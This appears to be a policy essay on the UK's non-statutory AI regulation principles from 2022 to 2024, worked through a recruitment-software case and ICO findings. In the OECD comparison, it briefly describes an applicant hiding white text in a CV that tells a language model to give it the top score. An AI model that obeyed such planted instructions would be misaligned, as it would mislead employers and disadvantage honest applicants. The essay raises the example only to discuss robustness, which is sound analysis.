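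The government's reply is that precaution has drawbacks of its own, and that it can monitor risks without making rules. In 2022, DCMS had already planned some form of "horizon scanning" for future risks. In the white paper, the government proposed a central team to monitor AI risks across the economy, including improbable but catastrophic ones. It also acknowledged that a pro-innovation approach means "tolerating a certain degree of risk". This position is more defensible than the 2022 formula because it allows for risks that are serious but unproven. In deciding whether a harm deserves attention, its severity and whether it could be undone matter more than whether it has already happened.

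### The start-up, in 2022 and in 2026

A company has to learn the rules of every regulator it deals with, and this is hardest for small companies. Industry told the government that incoherent regulation could drive a disproportionate number of smaller businesses out of the market. In 2019, 98.8% of businesses in the UK's digital sector had fewer than 50 employees. DCMS did not estimate what it cost a company to deal with several regulators, and relied instead on its example of the start-up that hesitated to expand from customer service into legal, financial and medical advice.

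DCMS promised that regulators would make clear to this company what they expected of its technology and internal processes. They could issue guidance on licences, technical standards and whether named individuals had to take responsibility for particular tasks, and would do so jointly or at least in coordination. The company would then spend less on lawyers and more on its product, and the public would gain easier access to legal and financial advice. DCMS did not say which regulators it had in mind.

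As a provider of customer service, the company would deal with the ICO over personal data and the CMA over the treatment of consumers. The law here is now fairly clear. The DRCF notes that new rules on unfair trading came into force in April 2025, and Ashurst reports that the CMA has published practical guidance on using agents in consumer services. The EHRC would also take an interest if the product treated some groups of customers worse than others. The company would remain subject to all three regulators whatever it did next.

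Legal advice would involve the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which Lexkara lists among the regulators responsible for AI in law firms. The authority regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, so its rules would affect the start-up indirectly if it sold its software to them. If the start-up sold advice directly to the public, the authority might not regulate it at all, because anyone in England and Wales may give general legal advice and only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, require authorisation. The specialist regulator could therefore have no role in the riskier case, where a tenant without a lawyer relies on the chatbot's answer.

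The company would not know its liability either. Smakman explains that a user who sues over bad advice may have to prove that the developer fell short of a "standard of care", which nobody has properly defined because the technology is so new. If the chatbot invents a legal rule, it is unclear whether failing to prevent this counts as negligence. This uncertainty harms the user, and it is the kind that DCMS had promised to remove for the company.

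If the company offered financial advice, it would come under the FCA, whose system is much stricter. A firm generally needs the FCA's authorisation before it can advise people on investments, whether the advice comes from a person or from software. This is expensive, but the company can find out what it has to do. It might also get help with the overlap between regulators. The DRCF has published a case study in which several regulators, including the CMA and the FCA, informally advised a business on the relevant laws. This is the nearest thing to what DCMS described in 2022, though the advice is only informal and is given to one firm at a time.

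Medical advice would involve the MHRA only if the product counted as a medical device. According to Smakman, that depends on whether the product is "intended for a medical purpose", and a chatbot marketed as offering wellbeing or emotional support is unlikely to qualify. The start-up could therefore call its product a diagnostic tool and comply with the rules for medical devices, or call it a wellbeing companion and probably avoid them, though the software might give much the same answers either way. This means that a system meant to regulate AI by its use instead regulates it by how companies describe it, and rewards them for vague descriptions.

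Smakman, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, was reporting on a study in which the institute and AWO tested the law on four such assistants: one for mental wellbeing, one for purchases and investments, one for legal advice, and a general companion that gradually pushes its user towards intolerant political views. They found significant gaps in every case. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that the law of England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection". That is too sweeping for a financial product covered by the FCA's rules. A more measured passage of the study, quoted by the law firm Wiggin, describes the law as "an awkward fit" where it does apply.

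By 2026 the start-up would probably be selling an agent that could handle a customer's tenancy dispute, savings and prescriptions in a single conversation. DCMS imagined a company that moved from one regulated field to the next and could prepare for each in turn, but an agent can enter all of them at once. The law firm Ashfords warns businesses in *Agentic AI* not to wait for a future AI law before they deal with this. That is good advice, but the company must still work out for itself how a number of separate laws fit together, much as it did in 2022.

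### What respondents said in 2022

More than 130 organisations and individuals responded to DCMS's call for evidence, and officials met 39 stakeholders while it was open. They included start-ups and large technology companies, researchers, lawyers, trade unions, regulators, local government and the devolved administrations. The UK government summarised their views in an annex to the white paper.

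It reported "strong support" for context-specific regulation by existing regulators. Many respondents expected this approach to encourage innovation and thought it proportionate for a fast-changing technology. But they asked for more practical detail, especially on how much risk was acceptable, what companies would have to do to comply, and how the parts of the approach would fit together.

Many respondents, especially from industry, wanted a clear framework for managing risk, and several thought the government or a central body should describe what counted as an "unacceptable risk". Others reported expensive and time-consuming confusion where no regulator was clearly responsible for an issue. Many wanted central coordination, with suggestions ranging from a bigger role for the DRCF to a new body or a lead regulator. Some doubted that anyone could enforce principles that had no basis in law.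 Companies had welcomed flexibility but also wanted some of the certainty that a central list provides, and the government acknowledged this trade-off between certainty and agility. It kept regulators in charge of the rules and proposed new central functions to monitor risk and coordinate their work.

Some respondents also wanted the government to settle who was legally liable when AI caused harm. They suggested that placing more responsibility on the developers of foundation models, often large companies, would ease the burden on smaller firms that build on those models. A number asked for an explicit reference to human rights, and a few asked for one to environmental sustainability.

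The summary needs to be read with some care because the government was describing responses to its own proposal. It used words such as "many" and "some" without giving counts, so readers cannot tell how large the majority was or whether the unions agreed with the technology companies. Elsewhere in the white paper, the government said that the approach had been welcomed "particularly by industry", which suggests less enthusiasm among others. Some academics openly criticised the approach the following year. The *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper*, published through the University of Bristol, disputes that the government's model was balanced or proportionate, and that its principles improved on the existing patchwork of laws.

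### Did lighter regulation attract investment?

The government expected its approach to bring investment to the UK, and in the white paper it called the approach "a strong incentive" for foreign AI businesses to establish themselves there. The figures it published do not show that this happened, because they describe an industry that was already doing well under the old arrangements. The $4.65 billion of private investment that DCMS cited was from 2021, before the policy existed. The white paper adds that UK AI companies earned an estimated £10.6 billion in 2022 and employed more than 50,000 people full-time in AI roles, but DCMS had only published its proposals in the middle of that year and no regulator had yet applied them.

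To show an effect, a study would have to estimate how much investors would have put into the UK under stricter rules. Comparing the UK with the EU since 2022 would not be enough, because the two also differ in their universities, their capital markets and the number of AI companies they started with. In addition, the EU's requirements for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, so they can only have affected investment through investors' expectations.

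The advantage may also be modest. Many respondents in 2022 feared that companies selling in several countries would follow the strictest rules they faced. A British developer of recruitment software that wants customers in Germany will have to meet the EU's requirements anyway, and may not find it worthwhile to build a second version for the UK. Lighter rules at home would help such a company only with products it does not plan to export.

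## The six principles

DCMS left the detailed rules to regulators but wanted them all to work from the same six cross-sectoral principles, which it described as early proposals and set out in little more than two pages. Under these principles, people should use AI safely, and AI systems should be secure and work as designed. Systems should also be fair and suitably transparent. A legal person should be responsible for them, and anyone they affect should have a way to challenge the results. DCMS added that it did not intend "an extensive new framework of rights for individuals". Regulators had no legal duty to apply the principles.

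The press sometimes confused the principles with another list. Infosecurity Magazine reported "four cross-sectoral principles": context-specific, pro-innovation and risk-based, coherent, and proportionate and adaptable. These are features of the regulatory framework and describe how the government and regulators should work, while the six principles are about AI itself and the organisations that build and use it. An employer can treat applicants fairly, for example, but only a system of regulation can be "coherent" in DCMS's sense of simple, clear, predictable and stable. The mistake is easy to make, because DCMS put the four features in its executive summary and did not set out the six principles until page 13. The prime minister's four guardrails of November 2026 are another separate list.

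Software that ranks job applicants illustrates what the principles add to existing law. The ICO's *Key findings*, part of a March 2026 report on automated recruitment, gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Suppose a supermarket chain in the same position buys a program that scores each CV against the job description. The program comes from a small software company, which built it on a bigger developer's large language model. The supermarket's recruiters read the 500 highest-scoring CVs, and the program sends everyone else a rejection.

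### Safe use

DCMS expected every regulator, even those for which safety had never been a main concern, to assess how likely AI was to endanger people in its field and to respond in proportion. It thought the danger more obvious in healthcare and critical infrastructure, but warned that unforeseen risks could appear elsewhere. DCMS asked that requirements stay "commensurate with actual risk" and comparable with those for the same activity without AI.

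The supermarket's program is unlikely to injure anybody. In its 2023 white paper, the UK government counted damage to mental health as a safety risk, and repeated automatic rejections could be distressing, but so could repeated rejections by human recruiters. Product safety law covers goods such as toys and electrical equipment, not a program that a business uses to sort CVs. A regulator could reasonably decide that the safety principle requires nothing here.

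The comparison with non-AI uses makes sense for a single decision, but it does not account for scale. A prejudiced recruiter affects only the vacancies they handle, whereas a faulty ranking program may reject people at every company that buys it. In 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights warned that harms from AI in general may occur very quickly and on a huge scale.

### Security and working as designed

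Under this principle, DCMS wanted AI systems to be technically secure and to do reliably what their makers claim. It asked for tests and proof of how well a system works and resists attack, and for relevant, representative, high-quality data. Regulators would decide what counted as proof. The requirements for testing and data were "subject to considerations of context and proportionality", and a system had to be reliable only in "conditions of normal use".

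Data protection law already requires the supermarket to keep its applicants' CVs secure, but no statute specifically requires it to use software that can tell good candidates from bad ones. If the rankings are useless, the supermarket can complain to the vendor under their contract, but the rejected applicants are not parties to that contract and will probably never learn of the problem.

Some of these products work poorly. When the ICO audited providers of recruitment tools in 2024, at least one described its accuracy as "at least better than random", according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons. *Humanless Resources*, by the campaign group Privacy International, describes tests of two platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. The group's researchers created ten identical job advertisements and ten candidates with the same CV, and had each candidate apply for one of the jobs. They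 ran the test once for a technical job and once for a legal one. Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide whether a candidate got an interview. CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job description scored higher than CVs written by people, even though the ChatGPT CVs left out the names of employers and universities.

These were small tests with invented candidates, and Manatal says its AI features are still in beta, so the results do not show how often real applicants lose out. But a program that cannot score the same CV consistently is not doing what its maker claims. In the supermarket's case, the principle would add most to existing law here, if a regulator had the power and the will to enforce it.

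### Transparency and explainability

DCMS thought that in most settings the difficulty of explaining an AI system's reasoning posed "no substantial risk". Where the public or businesses would benefit from knowing more, regulators could require an organisation to provide information, either in advance or afterwards, about the system's purpose, the data behind it, its logic, and who was accountable for it. DCMS also told regulators to take account of confidential information and intellectual property, which would allow the supermarket's vendor to argue that its scoring method is a trade secret.

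The strongest proposal in this otherwise cautious paper was that regulators might prohibit high-risk decisions that nobody can explain. DCMS gave the example of a tribunal, where people have a right to challenge the logic of an accusation. It did not say which regulator could impose such a ban.

For job applicants, existing law is more precise than the principle. The UK GDPR requires the supermarket to tell applicants how it uses their personal data, and to give them a copy if they ask. The supermarket has further duties when it makes automated decisions, including giving meaningful information about the logic involved. These further duties apply to the 9,500 people the program rejects, because recruiters never open the CVs with low scores. They would not apply if a recruiter had seriously considered each application, even if the recruiter could see the score.

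### Fairness

DCMS proposed leaving regulators to define fairness for their own fields, decide where it was relevant "(which it may not always be)", and set requirements for the organisations they regulate. It said that high-impact decisions, and the data used to reach them, should be "justifiable and not arbitrary", and gave insurance, credit scoring and job applications as examples.

That qualification is reasonable for a program that looks for scratches on machinery, since it makes no decisions about people. But DCMS gave no test for when fairness was irrelevant, so a regulator could have set it aside where the people affected would have disagreed.

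The law gives job applicants firmer protection. Under the Equality Act 2010, the supermarket must not reject people because of characteristics such as sex, race, age or disability. It may also break the law if its program unintentionally puts people who share one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage, unless it can justify the method. Data protection law separately requires it to use personal data fairly.

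The Equality Act does not prohibit decisions that are merely arbitrary. If the program marks down everyone who lists chess as a hobby, the rejected chess players have no discrimination claim, though they might persuade the ICO that the supermarket used their data unfairly. DCMS's wording would cover them, but they could not enforce it.

### A responsible legal person

The principle on responsibility has the firmest wording of the six and is the only one DCMS did not qualify by context, proportion or relevance. DCMS wrote that accountability for AI's outcomes, and legal liability, "must always rest with an identified or identifiable legal person".

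A legal person need not be a human being. Companies, councils and many charities are legal persons too, and can own property, sign contracts and defend lawsuits in their own name. DCMS explicitly included such bodies with the phrase "whether corporate or natural". The principle would therefore not require the supermarket to name an employee who answers for the ranking program, but it would rule out the excuse that nobody is responsible because the software acted alone.

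The principle does not settle whether the supermarket, the vendor or the developer of the language model should be responsible. DCMS mentioned the Law Commission's recommendation that responsibility for self-driving vehicles should shift from drivers to manufacturers and operators, but did not suggest an equivalent for other products.

Under data protection law, organisations are responsible for the tools they use to process personal data even if they did not build them, according to the ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, part of its 2026 recruitment report. The regulator takes the same view of AI agents. Richard Nevinson of the ICO said in October 2026 that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Some contracts between employers and vendors that the ICO saw during its 2024 audit were vague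 about who was responsible for what, according to A&O Shearman's *UK ICO makes recommendations on AI in recruitment*.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks the law puts too much of the burden on companies like the supermarket. It found that large developers are far too free to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm. This criticism is fair when a fault lies deep inside a model. But the supermarket should not escape responsibility altogether, because it chose to let the program reject people without human review, and it can test the rankings and stop using them.

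### Redress and contestability

DCMS mainly wanted its last principle to preserve rights that people already had. It wrote that the use of AI should not remove the ability of "an affected individual or group" to contest an outcome, subject to context and proportionality. Regulators would take proportionate measures "in relevant regulated situations" and would have to decide which situations those were. Recruitment has no dedicated regulator, so it was unclear whether the principle would apply to the supermarket.

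A rejected job applicant's rights depend on whether software alone made the decision. If it did, the applicant can ask how the decision was made, contest it and request that a person review it, according to the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). Parliament has since rewritten the data protection rules that provide these rights, with effect from 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). If a recruiter had properly considered the application, the applicant would have no general right to contest the rejection. British employers may reject people for poor reasons as long as those reasons are lawful, so the applicant would need specific grounds, such as discrimination, to bring a claim.

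Simple filters are also an exception. Many employers begin with yes/no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and automatically remove anyone who gives the wrong answer. The ICO does not count this as a decision under these rules, because the software applies a fixed rule and does not evaluate the person. An applicant who ticks the wrong box by mistake therefore has less protection than one who gets a low score from the ranking program.

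Even applicants who have these rights may find them hard to use. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* describes one employer that told candidates they could ask for human intervention in its interview chatbot's decisions, but had no method for handling such requests. Employers almost always reported that rejected candidates rarely queried or contested a decision. The ICO could not explain why. Perhaps most candidates accept the result, but some may not know that software rejected them.

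### When the principles conflict

DCMS asked regulators to interpret and "prioritise" the principles, but did not say what to do when two of them conflict, as happens quite easily in recruitment.

The principle that AI should work as designed can conflict with the fairness principle when a program learns from past decisions. The ICO gives the example of a company that trains a hiring tool on data about its previous successful hires for a role, all of them men in their mid- to late forties. The tool may find similar people, as its designers wanted, and put everyone else at a disadvantage. The Equality Act gives priority to fairness in this case, since the company would find it very hard to justify such a method.

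Transparency can make the rankings less reliable, because applicants who know the scoring criteria can tailor their CVs to them. The ICO therefore does not expect employers to publish anything that would let candidates "game the system", but it wants them to say how they use the tool, how accurate it is and what safeguards are in place. This is a sensible compromise, though secrecy may protect the rankings less than employers hope. ChatGPT wrote CVs for Privacy International from the job description, without the scoring criteria, and they still scored higher than the human ones.

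Checking for unfairness can also conflict with privacy. To find out whether the program disadvantages an ethnic group, the supermarket needs to know its applicants' ethnicity, which is sensitive information. Some vendors have tried to predict ethnicity from people's names. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the ICO found these predictions too inaccurate for monitoring bias, and possibly unlawful if the vendor had no valid legal basis and had not told the candidates. Monitoring was also often limited to gender, ethnicity and age, so it would not detect a program that marked down disabled people.

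The employers in the ICO's later study had a better solution. According to the ICO, most of their tools ended with an optional question about demographic details, and the employers used the answers to monitor bias, not to choose candidates. Applicants who skip the question leave gaps in the data, but nobody has to guess their demographic details. DCMS's list doesn't help resolve this conflict because privacy is not one of the six principles.

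### Comparison with the OECD principles

DCMS said its list built on the OECD's principles for AI, which the UK had helped to develop. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out five principles and, like the UK list, is not legally binding. The table shows how the two lists correspond, and adds the five principles that replaced DCMS's six in the 2023 white paper.

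| DCMS, 2022 | Closest OECD principle, 2019 | White paper, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe use | Robustness, security and safety | Safety, security and robustness |
| Security and working as designed | Robustness, security and safety | Safety, security and robustness |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Appropriate transparency and explainability |
| Fairness | Human-centred values and fairness | Fairness |
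| A responsible legal person | Accountability | Accountability and governance |
| Redress or contestability | Part of transparency and explainability | Contestability and redress |
| None | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | None |

The biggest omission is the OECD's first principle, that AI should benefit "people and the planet", for instance by reducing inequality and protecting the environment. DCMS had a practical reason to leave this out, since a regulator of medical devices can do little about inequality in general. It is less clear why DCMS kept only fairness from a principle that also covers human rights, democratic values, privacy and labour rights. Existing UK law protects most of these, but it also prohibits discrimination, and DCMS still included fairness.

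DCMS also left out human oversight. The OECD asks for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", where they suit the context. In the supermarket's case, this would at least raise the question of whether a person should look at the CVs the program rejects. None of DCMS's six principles raises that question directly.

The OECD is stricter than DCMS on reliability. It expects systems to function appropriately in normal use and under "foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". For example, an applicant might hide a line of white text in a CV instructing the language model to give it the top score. DCMS's wording does not clearly cover this, because it is not normal use, but any vendor could foresee it. Unlike DCMS, the OECD also asks developers and users to keep track of a system's data, processes and decisions so that others can analyse its results later.

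DCMS went further than the OECD in two respects. It said that legal liability must always rest with someone, whereas the OECD expects organisations to be accountable for the proper functioning of AI according to their roles but does not mention legal liability. DCMS also made the ability to challenge a result a separate principle, while the OECD treats it as a reason for giving people information.

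In May 2024 the OECD revised its list to add references to disinformation and environmental sustainability. It also asked for mechanisms to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm, according to the current text of its recommendation. DCMS's 2022 principles have no equivalent to these additions.

### From six principles to five

In the 2023 white paper, the UK government said it had "updated and strengthened" the principles in response to feedback. It merged safety with security and robustness because the concepts overlap considerably. The merger itself matters little, and the new wording is stricter in one way: systems should now work reliably throughout their life cycle, not only in normal use. But the government dropped the request for relevant, representative and high-quality data from the principle. That is a loss in recruitment, where poor training data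 is an obvious source of bias.

The fairness principle improved the most. It says that AI systems should not undermine people's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes. The government listed the laws that regulators should consider, including the Equality Act, the Human Rights Act, data protection law and consumer law, and expected joint guidance where several regulators had an interest. It also dropped the remark that fairness might not always be relevant. The supermarket now has a list of laws to check instead of a vague aim, although all of those laws already applied.

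The government replaced the requirement for a responsible legal person with a new principle of accountability and governance. Under this principle, organisations should take "appropriate measures" to make sure that AI functions properly, and there should be clear lines of accountability from development to use. The government suggested that companies document key decisions, assess the impact of their systems and allow audits where appropriate. This gives companies a better idea of what to do, but it is less useful to someone who wants compensation, because the principle no longer requires legal liability to rest with anybody. In practice the loss may be small, since DCMS had never said which company should pay.

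The government now distinguished transparency, which means giving people appropriate information about a system, from explainability, which means how far they can understand its decisions. People directly affected should be able to find out enough to enforce their rights. The government left out both the mention of intellectual property and the possible ban on decisions that nobody can explain. It noted that some AI decisions may be no harder to explain than human ones.

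The principle on redress changed in smaller ways. It now covers outcomes that are harmful or create a material risk of harm, and encourages informal ways to complain as well as formal ones. It no longer mentions groups. That mention might have mattered to a trade union that wanted to challenge a ranking program on behalf of many applicants. The government also said its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress "at this stage".

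### Transparency and fairness in practice

The ICO has since worked out in some detail what transparency and fairness require of employers. It gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for its report on hiring, *Recruitment rewired*. The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them. Employers with something to hide had little reason to volunteer, so practice elsewhere may well be worse.

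The ICO's main finding was that many employers were probably letting software make decisions alone, often without realising it. These employers believed their staff were meaningfully involved, so they had not put in place the safeguards the law requires when software decides alone. The supermarket could easily make the same mistake, because its recruiters read CVs, but not those of rejected applicants.

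The ICO interprets transparency as a duty to inform candidates when the employer collects their data, when they ask for it, and when software makes a decision about them. One employer used a tool to score CVs but told candidates only that screening "may be automated". The ICO judged this insufficient because the employer did not explain what tools it used or how they affected decisions, or tell candidates about the decisions in their own cases. It also thinks a link to a long privacy policy, or to the vendor's policy, is unlikely to be enough. The supermarket would therefore have to explain its scoring in its own words, and tell each rejected applicant about the decision and how to contest it.

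The white paper described the MHRA's plans for guidance on the transparency and interpretability of AI used as a medical device. The Glass Box project would consider how far people can interpret such a system and what this means for its safety and effectiveness. On transparency, the ICO asks whether an applicant knows enough to challenge a decision, whereas the MHRA is concerned with whether people can use a device safely. DCMS had wanted regulators to adapt its principles in this way, and here the difference seems justified.

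For the ICO, fairness means that organisations use personal information in ways people reasonably expect and without unjustified adverse effects on them. It applied this definition to an employer whose software interviewed candidates by text chat and rated them green, amber or red. A red rating did not automatically exclude anyone, but there was no evidence that the employer regularly checked the ratings for accuracy or bias, and it did not track how often its recruiters offered a job to someone rated red. The ICO concluded that the processing was probably unfair. On this reading, the supermarket can be acting unfairly by failing to check whether its program discriminates, even before anyone has shown that it does.

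Other employers did better. Many said they had asked vendors about bias tests or run their own trials, and some reviewed the results every month. Trade unions and civil society groups told the ICO that employers should routinely monitor and report on results for all candidates together, rather than focus on whether a particular person had been treated fairly. They have a point, because a rejected applicant can rarely see a pattern that is obvious across 10,000 applicants.

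The ICO also wrote to 16 organisations likely to be using automated decisions in recruitment, and all of them committed to acting on its recommendations, according to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process with the right safeguards* (2026). It is not yet known whether candidates have noticed any difference.

The ICO's expectations rest on the UK GDPR, so it could have set them without any principles from DCMS. They are still developing. In March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising,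 still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

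## Why the principles were given no legal force

In its paper, DCMS proposed putting the six principles on a "non-statutory footing", meaning that no Act of Parliament would contain them, and added that they "will not necessarily translate into mandatory obligations". The July 2022 press release described them as principles "that regulators must apply", but no law required this, and the release later said only that regulators "will be asked to interpret and implement" them.

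### What a regulator can do with a principle

Parliament sets each regulator's objectives and powers, and a court can overturn a decision that goes beyond them. A minister cannot change those limits by publishing a principle. A regulator can use the principle to set its priorities and to write guidance on how existing law applies. A regulator with the power to make rules can go further. The FCA, for example, could require banks to test their credit-scoring models, as long as the rule served its statutory objectives. The banks' duty to comply would then come from financial services law rather than from DCMS's paper.

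A regulator without such a power can do little more than advise. If the supermarket's recruitment program gave two identical CVs different scores, it would fall short of the principle that AI should work as designed. The ICO could criticise this in guidance, but it could not fine anyone without establishing a breach of data protection law. The same principle can therefore become a binding rule for a bank but remain only advice for a shop. DCMS acknowledged that many regulators had the flexibility to put the principles into practice, "but not all".

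In February 2024, DSIT told regulators in its guidance, *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles*, that the principles were voluntary, that they did not override legislation, and that how to consider them was "ultimately at regulators' discretion". A regulator could hold a company legally to account only if the company fell within its remit. Regulators that avoid making special rules for particular technologies could disregard parts of the guidance if they were satisfied that their existing framework covered AI well enough.

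### Speed, revision and burden

DCMS wanted to be able to monitor the principles and update them if necessary, so that the approach stayed "agile enough to respond to the rapid pace of change". A bill usually takes months to draft and more months to pass, but a department can revise a policy paper at any time. Within eight months, the government had replaced the six principles with five without asking Parliament. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT four months after DCMS published its paper also supported the government's argument, because anyone drafting an AI Act in the summer of 2022 would not have known how quickly the public would take up chatbots.

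The UK government also warned in its 2023 white paper that "rigid and onerous legislative requirements on businesses" could hold back innovation, and said it needed better evidence before deciding on legislation. It reported that industry had strongly supported starting without a statute, though some businesses and regulators thought the government would have to go further.

This argument does not distinguish between a law that tells companies how to build or use AI, which could certainly burden them, and a law that tells regulators to consider five general aims. The second kind imposes nothing on companies directly, although regulators might ask more of them as a result.

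An Act can be flexible, because Parliament often lets ministers change the details later through regulations, which is much quicker than passing a new Act. Lord Holmes's 2023 *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, for example, would have let a minister use regulations to change the functions of its proposed AI Authority or dissolve it. The need for flexibility is a strong argument against a detailed code for AI, but a much weaker one against a short duty on regulators.

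### Regulators, companies and individuals

The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in 2023 that regulators have to put their statutory duties first, so they may have to give a principle less weight, or ignore it, if it appears to conflict with one of those duties. Some regulators had told the government that they might "lack the statutory basis to consider the application of the principles". This is a more basic problem than being unable to issue fines, because a public body that bases decisions on aims outside its remit risks a legal challenge.

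Principles also do not give regulators access to information. A regulator may need to see the code and data behind an AI system to audit it, and not every regulator can demand them. The institute singled out education regulators, which cannot compel organisations to publish particular data or share it with the people who use their services.

Companies gain less from voluntary principles than DCMS's promise of clarity suggests. A company that follows all of them can still break data protection or equality law, and its good intentions will not be a defence. Officials can also revise the principles easily, which makes it harder for a company to plan a product several years ahead. For example, a vendor that had rewritten its contracts in 2022 because DCMS said that legal liability must always rest with an identifiable legal person would have found eight months later that the government had dropped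 this requirement.

People harmed by AI are in the weakest position, because they cannot enforce the principles. According to the UK government's 2024 response to its white paper consultation, most respondents said that existing ways to contest AI-related harms or get redress were inadequate. They noted that such harms can be hard to identify and that the cost of going to court often puts people off.

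### The promise of a review

DCMS promised to keep the principles' voluntary status under review, and wrote that it could not "rule out the need for legislation" to strengthen regulators' powers, improve coordination or create new institutions. It expected to give regulators new powers over particular uses of AI only "by exception", where nothing else could deal with a high-impact risk. It also planned to consider whether some high-risk areas needed an agreed timeline for regulators to turn the principles into guidance.

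This is a reasonable answer to the objections, as long as the review can reach a conclusion. But DCMS set no date for one, and did not say what would count as evidence that the voluntary approach had failed. Failure is also hard to spot, since regulators don't have to tell anyone when they set a principle aside.

### A duty to have "due regard"

In the white paper, the government partly accepted the criticism. It would still begin without legislation, but "when parliamentary time allows" it expected to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. Regulators would have to show that they had taken the principles into account, but could conclude that a particular principle required no action in their field. The government thought this would give regulators a clear mandate while leaving room for their judgement. It also planned to consider exemptions in areas such as national security.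 If monitoring showed that the voluntary approach was working, the government would not introduce the duty.

British law already contains duties of this kind. Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The duty governs how they make a decision and does not dictate the result, but courts enforce it. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex.

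The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted regulators to have a statutory duty to consider the principles, but feared that the duty alone would be too easy to satisfy. A regulator might just tell the government that it had considered them, or offer minimal evidence of having done so when it set its strategy. The institute therefore recommended that regulators also report their progress to Parliament against specified indicators and publish data that outsiders could use to check that progress. It also asked the government to explore a common set of AI powers for all regulators.

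The police case suggests that judges would expect more than a bare statement. But someone would have to bring a case first, and few people would have the money or motive to sue a regulator over how it had weighed a principle. Regular reports to Parliament would probably have put more pressure on regulators than the duty itself.

The duty would also have left two of the earlier problems unsolved. It would have applied to regulators and not to companies, so a rejected job applicant still could not have sued the supermarket for breaching a principle. It also would not have extended any regulator's remit. A legal regulator with a duty to consider fairness would still have had no authority over an AI system that wrote people's wills, because will-writing is not one of the activities that need authorisation.

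The government asked about the duty in its consultation, which drew 409 written responses. Most of those who answered this question agreed that the duty would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates. Nearly a quarter said that regulators would need more resources to carry it out properly. Around a third wanted further targeted legislation, and many of these suggested wider powers for regulators. Others warned that rushing the duty could disrupt regulation and innovation, and preferred to see how the voluntary approach worked first.

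In its February 2024 response, the government welcomed the support for the duty and repeated that it expected to introduce it after an initial period. But it also wrote that it "will not rush to legislate", and it took no step towards a bill. It said it would evaluate whether the duty was necessary and effective. Its decision would depend partly on the AI plans it had just asked regulators to publish.

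### The regulators' plans of spring 2024

Ministers had written to 13 regulators asking each for an update on its strategic approach to AI by 30 April 2024. They were the ICO, Ofcom, the CMA, the FCA, the Bank of England, the EHRC, the MHRA, the Health and Safety Executive, and the regulators of energy, nuclear safety, legal services, schools and exams. The government also asked for an update from the Office for Product Safety and Standards, part of a government department.

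No statute required a reply, so the exercise was a fair test of what ministers could get by asking. They wanted each regulator to cover:

- the steps it was taking in line with the white paper
- the AI risks in its field and what it was doing about them
- its current ability to deal with AI, compared with what it needed
- its plans for the next 12 months.

All 13 regulators answered, and the UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024) lists their updates. The list, published on 1 May, omits the Office for Product Safety and Standards, the only one of the 14 bodies inside a government department. The trade association techUK counted 12 plans on the day of the deadline and called them a "litmus test" of whether the government could deliver its approach.

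The documents committed regulators to much less. The government let each regulator decide the form and substance of its update, and Ofcom's was its general plan of work for 2024/25, according to Wiggin's *Regulators publish updates on strategic approaches to AI*. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in its *UK Regulatory Outlook* (2024), found "wide variation" in how engaged the regulators were. Laird, of the law firm Gowling WLG, noted that the exams regulator, Ofqual, was prioritising the precautionary principle while staying open to innovations that complied with its rules. Caution makes sense where a faulty system could give thousands of pupils the wrong grade, but it was not what ministers meant by "pro-innovation", and nothing obliged Ofqual to share their priorities. A regulator could also have abandoned its plan later without breaking any law.

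It is also hard to tell whether the request changed what regulators did. The MHRA had started its programme on AI in medical devices in 2021, and the government described the MHRA's and ICO's work as existing plans that happened to align with the principles. Ministers had mostly written to bodies that already had good reasons to work on AI. They did not write to the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate, although the white paper had suggested it help produce guidance on recruitment software. A reply from a small body with little AI work would have been better evidence that asking was enough.

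The Conservatives lost the general election nine weeks after the deadline, and left office without introducing the duty.

### Lord Holmes's bills

Members of either House who are not ministers can introduce private members' bills, but these seldom become law without the government's support. Lord Holmes introduced one in the House of Lords on 22 November 2023. According to SCL's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill has first reading in the House of Lords* (2023), the bill contained the same five principles as the white paper and would also have required organisations that develop, deploy or use AI to be transparent about it, test it thoroughly and comply with existing law.

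Unlike the government's plan, Holmes's bill placed the duty to "have regard" to the principles on a new AI Authority rather than on the existing regulators. Holmes (2025) explains in *AI Regulation Report* that the authority would have monitored how well the whole framework was working and whether the principles were being put into practice. This would have made somebody legally responsible for noticing when a regulator ignored a principle, which nobody was under the voluntary approach. But it would also have created a new central body, which the government had decided against.

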